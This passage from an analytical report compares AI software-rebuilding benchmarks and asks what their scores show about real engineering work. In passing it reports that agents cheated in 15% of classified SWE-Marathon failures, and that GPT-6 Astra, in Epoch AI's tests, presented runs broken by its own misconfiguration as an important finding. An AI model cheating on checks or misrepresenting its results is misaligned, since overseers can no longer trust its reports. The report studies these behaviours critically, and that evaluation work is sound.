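| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% |

All 13 models did worse on NL2Repo-Bench than on E2E-SWE, although NL2Repo-Bench's projects are typically smaller. Ding and colleagues suspect that many of its tasks are practically unsolvable because the descriptions omit something or the tests are too narrow. They have an interest in saying so, but the results support them. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third on E2E-SWE but last on NL2Repo-Bench, which would be strange if both benchmarks measured the same ability.

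In the benchmark's own quality check, an AI judge explained every failure in 744 attempts. It attributed at least one failure to the task itself in 3.9% of attempts, and removing those failures would have changed 2.2% of attempts from failed to solved.

Ding and colleagues also looked for memorized code by measuring what share of the 12-token sequences in a model's program appear in the original. For Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half the sequences matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and the highest overlaps were around 98%. These models can evidently reproduce long stretches of some public projects, but this didn't clearly help them solve the tasks. Opus 5's solve rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on its high-overlap tasks than on the rest, but with only 25 such tasks the standard error is about 10 points.

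Newer models score even higher on a smaller benchmark of the same kind. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a requirements document and a list of the exact commands and functions the software must offer. As of 18 October, GPT-6 Astra had solved 15 of the 17 tasks using the Codex scaffold, and Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 14 using OpenCode. Running Astra on all 17 tasks cost $81.

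Those scores probably overstate how well the models would do on unfamiliar projects. Yang, Shi and colleagues deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known software that models have very likely seen in training. Each score also comes from a single run per task, so luck may partly explain why Astra solved only 12 tasks in OpenCode.

### SWE-Marathon

In June 2026, Desai and colleagues published 20 much longer tasks, which they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours each. Some tasks give the agent existing code. In one, it must port Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, from Go to Rust. Other tasks describe a product to build, such as a spreadsheet or a chat service similar to Slack. Seven tasks involve training AI models, speeding up code or solving an optimisation problem, so the overall score doesn't measure only rebuilding.

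Grading varies by task. A Java language server, which analyzes Java code for code editors, must match an existing one on 68,186 tests. Some tasks also require the software to run fast enough. For four of the five product clones, an AI agent operates the finished application through its interface, and the submission receives the lower of its two scores. In most tasks, the agent building the software can see some tests, but stricter ones are hidden.

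Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, five times on each task, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. None succeeded in as many as 30% of its attempts. The median attempt used 7.6 million tokens, but a few enormous ones raised the average to 27.2 million. The longest used 877 million, close to MirrorCode's June budget of a billion.

Attempts that used more tokens did not succeed more often. Within each task, the fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. With the Terminus 2 scaffold, none of the 71 attempts that used compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may not have caused these failures, because an agent that is stuck will keep going and need compaction. On MirrorCode, by contrast, agents have made steady progress through many rounds of compaction.

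Desai and colleagues also classified 526 failures from ten of the tasks. In 42% the agent submitted software that didn't work, in 31% it ran out of time, and in 15% it cheated. Almost all the failures also involved poor checking, so the agents might have noticed problems before submitting if they had written better tests.

### Copying a game from screenshots

A program's behaviour can also appear on screen instead of as text. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 25 web games, each at five levels of difficulty. The agent can click, press keys and take screenshots, but it can't see the code or any written rules. Within two hours it must produce a working copy and a list of the rules it has inferred.

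AI judges then compare the copy and the list with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest overall with 71.6%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 43.0%. Claude scored 93.1% for appearance, 67.4% for the rules in its code and 54.2% for its written list. All six models copied a game's appearance better than its rules, probably because one screenshot shows the colours and layout, while a rule may appear only after a particular sequence of moves.

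### Which scores can be compared

| Benchmark | Input | Size | Tests the agent can see | What counts as success | Limit per run | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode leaderboard | program to run, documentation | 15 programs, one with 61,000 lines | about two-thirds | every test | 10 billion tokens, 7 days | 64% (Fable 5, August) |
| ProgramBench | program to run, documentation | 200 programs, median 8,635 lines | none | every test | 6 hours, 1,000 steps | 1 of 200 (GPT-5.5, May) |
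| GameReplica | game on screen | 25 games at 5 levels | none | judges' average rating | 2 hours | 71.6% (Opus 4.8, September) |
| RepoMod-Bench | source code | 21 projects, 14 to 211,000 lines | none | share of tests passed | 4 hours | 48.2% (Opus 4.5, February) |
| SWE Refactor Bench | source code | 20 projects, 800 to 358,000 lines | none | points after three stages | 6 to 30 hours | 47.0 of 100 (Opus 5, August) |
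| E2E-SWE | description | 186 projects, median 7,360 lines | none | every test | 4 hours | 67.7% (Opus 5, October) |
| Zero2Repo | description | 17 projects | none | every test | 2 hours | 15 of 17 (GPT-6 Astra, October) |
| SWE-Marathon | mixed | 20 tasks, estimated at 40 to 400 hours | some, on most tasks | every required check | 2 to 10 hours | under 30% (June) |

The safest comparisons are between models in the same row, if they ran in the same scaffold under the same limits. Comparing the best scores in different rows is mostly misleading. For example, RepoMod-Bench's 48.2% is a share of tests passed, while SWE Refactor Bench's 47.0 comes from a scoring rule that gives zero to any run that misses a single check. RepoMod-Bench's results for Opus 4.5 are also a poor guide to what current models can translate, since Opus 5 solved three times as many E2E-SWE tasks as Opus 4.6, which is newer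 than Opus 4.5.

Comparing one model's results across two rows is more informative. Opus 4.6 solved 22.6% of E2E-SWE's tasks and none of ProgramBench's 200 programs. The original projects are similar in size, and both teams used simple scaffolds, hid the tests and required a perfect score. The difference may come from having to discover the programs' behaviour in ProgramBench.

But ProgramBench's larger test suites could produce much of the gap by themselves. If a rebuilt program had an independent 99% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 38 tests of a typical E2E-SWE task 68% of the time, and all 770 tests of a typical ProgramBench program 0.04% of the time. The true effect is smaller, partly because one E2E-SWE test may check several things. Even so, the two scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from discovery.

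Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 19 points on E2E-SWE and by 54 on MirrorCode's leaderboard. MirrorCode's larger programs, longer runs and need for probing apparently widen the gap, though the scores don't show which of these matters most.

To measure the effect of the input alone, researchers would have to give one model the same programs and tests under all three conditions, which none of these benchmarks does. MirrorCode's 22 public programs would be a good starting point because their tests, documentation and source code are already available, so researchers would only have to write the descriptions.

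## What a pass says about everyday engineering work

Even if memory and cheating explained none of a model's passes, each pass would show only that the model had rebuilt one program. METR claimed in April to have evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks. To get from there to the claim that AI can do weeks of an engineer's job takes a longer argument:

1. The model rebuilt the program.
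2. A person would need weeks to do the same.
3. Rebuilding a program resembles other engineering work that takes weeks.
4. Therefore, the model can do weeks-long engineering work.

The model rebuilt gotree, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. The time a person would need is an estimate, but "weeks" is probably right. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that rebuilding a program resembles other engineering work. Without that claim, we can conclude only that a model can do rebuilding work that would take a person weeks.

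A benchmark task has to resemble everyday engineering work only in the features that affect whether the model succeeds. That gotree deals with evolutionary trees instead of invoices probably matters little, but the agent also had a working program to consult and could see about two-thirds of the tests, which matters a great deal. Epoch AI expects success to carry over to unseen codebases, but that is a much smaller step than carrying over to a different kind of work.

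### What rebuilding leaves out

An agent rebuilding gotree in MirrorCode doesn't have to decide what the program should do, because the original developers already did. When it is unsure, it can run the reference binary and find out. On a new project, even the client often doesn't know exactly what the program should do. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that finds duplicate patient records. The engineer has to ask whether two records with the same name and birthday but different addresses belong to one patient, and the records office and the billing office may disagree.

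Models do badly on work where they have to piece the task together themselves. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built its AA-Briefcase benchmark from multi-week office projects, with the material scattered across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The same model scores 64% on MirrorCode's leaderboard. AA-Briefcase tests office work instead of programming, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from unclear instructions.

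Engineers rarely work alone for weeks. Colleagues change the same code, object to a design or leave halfway through the project. In a MirrorCode run, no one else changes the agent's files from beginning to end.

A rebuild also ends when the agent calls `submit`. Most software has to last for years after its first release, while people who didn't write it fix faults and add features. Many of the programs that models wrote for ProgramBench had nearly all their code in a few large files. Such a program can pass every test and still be hard to change.

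In other ways, rebuilding is harder than ordinary work. Few employers would ban third-party packages or reject a program because of an extra space. A model that fails on ruff might still write an excellent code formatter. Failing a MirrorCode task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do engineering work that takes weeks.

### Work that comes with a specification

Some paid work has the same form as a MirrorCode task. A bank replacing an old payments program still has the old one running and can use its outputs on last year's transactions as the expected answers. A team moving a program to a new programming language can also check the new version against the original. For this kind of work, a MirrorCode pass is fairly direct evidence of what a model can do, though it doesn't show how easy the code will be to maintain.

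Even here, someone has to work out which of the old program's faults customers rely on and which the new version should remove. Until then, the faults count as correct behaviour.

A company could also put other projects into this form by having people write an exact specification and tests first, but that adds work. Suppose a project takes an engineer 30 working days, with 10 spent settling what to build, 15 writing the code and 5 reviewing it. If an agent writes the code in one day, the project takes 16 days, which is only 1.9 times faster even though the coding is 15 times faster. If preparing the tests adds five days, the project takes 21 days and is only 1.4 times faster.

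How well this reply defends the argument depends on how much software work already has an exact specification and reliable tests, and MirrorCode can't measure that.

### Whether long tasks require more than short-task skill

A task that takes weeks may require a special ability to keep a long project coherent, or it may just consist of many short jobs. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell the difference.

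For example, an agent might have to make four repairs and succeed at each one 80% of the time when it does them separately. If the repairs are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A 41% success rate would therefore not indicate a particular weakness on long tasks. If the agent completed all four only 10% of the time, doing them in one run would have made them harder in some way.

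Peng and colleagues measure this gap with the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

In the example, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero means the agent does as well on the long task as its results on the separate stages predict, and a negative one means it does better. The residual doesn't identify the cause of a shortfall. The agent might have damaged the code in an earlier repair, lost track of the goal or struggled with a long history of commands.

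Two benchmarks that Peng and colleagues discuss suggest that agents have trouble building on their own work. ChainSWE contains 304 bugs arranged in 100 sequences. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. In the baseline setting, agents failed on later bugs 663 times, and in 318 of those cases the same agents could fix the bug from a correct version.

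SWE-Milestone has 98 larger development steps from seven projects. Agents scored about 80% or higher when they attempted the steps separately, but the best score for continuous work on the same code was 38%. Peng and colleagues point out that this difference isn't yet a horizon residual, because nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the whole sequence.

They also distinguish the amount of work in a task from the depth of its dependencies. Renaming a hundred unrelated items is a lot of work, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Changing how a program stores its data may take fewer steps, but each step depends on the earlier ones.

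gotree, with its largely independent commands, seems closer to the first case. If an agent could rebuild each of 40 commands 98% of the time, it would have about a 45% chance of rebuilding them all (0.98⁴⁰). An observed success rate near 45% would then add little to what its results on single commands already predicted. Rebuilding an interpreter such as Pkl is better evidence of sustained engineering, even apart from its larger size.

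MirrorCode could even produce a negative residual, because the visible tests let an agent repair a command it has broken, while the simple multiplication assumes that it can't. On a project without good tests, the same agent might leave the fault and build on it.

Measuring the residual for gotree would be difficult. The agent chooses its own internal design, so researchers couldn't give it half of the original code and expect the half it writes to fit. They would also need many runs. In the four-repair example, 20 attempts at each repair and 20 at the whole task would give the residual a standard error of about 0.7, using Peng and colleagues' approximation, so the result of 1.41 would be only two standard errors from zero. Twenty full gotree runs would cost about $5,000.

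### Rewrites outside the benchmarks

Real rewrites are a more direct test of everyday engineering work than benchmarks are, because someone wants to use the result. But most reports of real rewrites come from the people who did the work, and people seldom write about rewrites that failed.

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran an experiment on a similar scale, in which AI agents wrote a C compiler. According to his February 2026 account for the company, 16 agents working in parallel produced about 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Carlini wrote no compiler code himself, but he designed the tests and the system that kept the agents working. He used GCC, an established compiler, as the reference. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, he had GCC compile most of its files and the new compiler the rest, which narrowed down where the faults were.

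The new compiler could build Linux, but it still needed GCC for one part of the startup code on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced were slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones.

Scientists have also used agents to rewrite software they needed for their own work. STAR is a widely used program that matches short pieces of genetic sequence to their positions in a genome. It has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and nobody actively maintains it. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes its rebuild in Rust as one of eight case studies that OpenAI published with academic partners. People set the goals and designed the checks, while agents wrote the code. The article does not give the cost.

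The team ran both programs on 10,000 reads from yeast. Their results agreed for 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired ones. MirrorCode would count this very good match as a failure. A biologist could perhaps accept a difference in two reads per thousand, if the differences don't favour one answer. Yeast has a much smaller genome than humans, so the rebuilt program could disagree with the original more often on human data.

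In another of the eight cases, agents rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, in Rust. The first versions of two advanced methods had faults that were hard to spot in the output. One method used the reciprocal of a setting, so a value of 4 would have acted as 0.25. Earlier comparisons with the original had missed a separate calculation fault, which the researchers found only after they ran the program on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers.

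A rewrite that works is of limited use if the people who maintain the software don't want to take it over. Philip Ewels led the team behind RustQC, which combines 15 quality-control tools for genetic data. He built a separate set of tests rather than let the AI models judge the accuracy of their own work. The new program cut one large job from more than 15 hours to about 15 minutes, but the author of FastQC, one of the original tools, declined to replace it with the Rust version. The team added its improvements to the existing Java program, which became three times faster.

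Some projects are much larger. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 33 working weeks to read it, so confidence in the result has to come mainly from tests. A game decompilation, which reconstructs source code from a compiled program, used over 500 billion tokens. That is 50 times MirrorCode's leaderboard budget for one run and would cost about $275,000 at the Pkl run's price per token. These numbers measure only how much work the agents did, and are poor evidence of unaided engineering ability without a record of how much people helped and how many faults remained.

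Anthropic also reports a large project that wasn't a rewrite. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. The agents had to make many design decisions that MirrorCode leaves out. But this is the company's account of its own model, and a prototype doesn't have to keep anyone's files safe for years. Starting up is also a much weaker test than matching thousands of recorded outputs.

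### Fixes that pass the tests but not the review

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, can reject code that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens with pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The fixes came from five models, including GPT-5 and the newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

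The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore expressed every result as a share of the human rate. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's fixes, the model's adjusted score would be 50% (34 / 68).

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when automated tests did, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't solve the original problem.

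The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable because most of the tasks are similar in length. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, says fast progress can soon close even large gaps. If horizons double every three to six months, going from 8 minutes to 50 takes about 8 to 16 months.

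That calculation assumes that models' scores from maintainers rise as quickly as their automated scores. METR found weak evidence that they don't. Scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable fixes. Each model had only one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewer's comments, as a human developer normally would. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. Newer models may do better.

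The result applies only partly to MirrorCode. SWE-bench Verified often has few tests for the behaviour that a fix should change, while MirrorCode has hundreds or thousands for each program, so a rebuild that passes them all is less likely to have a basic functional fault. But MirrorCode's tests don't measure code quality, and a 16,000-line program gives a reviewer far more to object to than the average human fix in METR's sample, which changed about 17 lines. The share of passing rebuilds that maintainers would accept could be higher or lower than half. METR could find out by asking gotree's maintainers to review the AI versions as if they were taking them over.

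### How models did on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the October results. They graded each piece of work against the criteria they would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

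The researchers would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for changes. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who already knew what the experiment should look like would probably have caught the mistake, but an automatic check that the code ran without errors would not.

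In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard for employees either. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

Epoch AI removes tasks that models have learned to do well enough. It dropped basic chart-making, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The remaining tasks are therefore the ones models still fail, which makes it less surprising that no model passed. The tasks also all come from the work of one research institute, and most of them aren't software engineering.

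Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. This pattern fits with models' success on MirrorCode, where the task is extremely well defined, and suggests that the same models would do worse on engineering projects that depend on judgement, even with the same amount of coding.

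### How training on rebuilds could raise the scores

Companies can train models on the same kind of task a benchmark uses, and scores may then rise faster than the models' ability to do other work. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ProgramBench's, provides 1,648 training environments where agents can practise rebuilding programs. Automatic tests show which attempts worked.

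The environments closely resemble ProgramBench's tasks, including the way agents write and filter the tests. The researchers left out projects that existing coding benchmarks use, so a model trained this way would have practised the same kind of task, but not on ProgramBench's own programs.

The team trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on records of attempts in these environments. They also built Program-Agent, a scaffold that separates the work into stages. One agent studies the original program and writes down what it does. A second agent writes the new version without access to the original. The first agent then compares the two programs and lists the differences. The writing and reviewing repeat for a fixed number of rounds, which keeps the agent from stopping too early.

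The average share of ProgramBench tests that the model passed rose as follows:

| | Without Program-Agent | With Program-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.87% | 55.71% |
| After training | 42.84% | 56.25% |

Training alone added 8 percentage points, and the scaffold alone added 21. With the scaffold in place, training added only half a point. The training may have mainly taught the model to explore the program and check its work, which the scaffold already forces it to do. Or the remaining tests may have been too hard for a model of this size, with or without training.

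With the scaffold, even the untrained model passed more tests than Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 51.2% in May with ProgramBench's simple scaffold. This supports Adamczewski's suspicion that the original evaluation understated the models' ability. It also makes ProgramBench scores hard to interpret as a measure of general ability, since a change in workflow alone can shift a model's score by 21 points.

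Some of what a model learns from this training should be useful elsewhere, such as writing complete programs, finding faults and keeping many parts consistent. Other habits, such as trying every option in a help text, checking for spaces at the ends of lines and copying the exact wording of error messages, are mostly useful for rebuilding, because an engineer who builds something new has no original program to match.

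If one company trains heavily on such environments and another doesn't, the first company's model could lead on MirrorCode without being better at ordinary engineering. Similarly, a jump in the solve rate between one company's successive models might partly reflect more training on rebuilding programs, so anyone who used it to predict progress on other weeks-long work could expect too much.

Researchers could measure this effect by testing the same model on several kinds of work before and after training. E2E-SWE would show whether the gain carries over to programs with written requirements, and a maintainer review would show whether the code had become easier to accept. If the ProgramBench score rose by 8 points but the other two results didn't change, the model would have learned ProgramBench's format. Similar gains on all three would be evidence that practice at rebuilding programs makes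 a model better at engineering.
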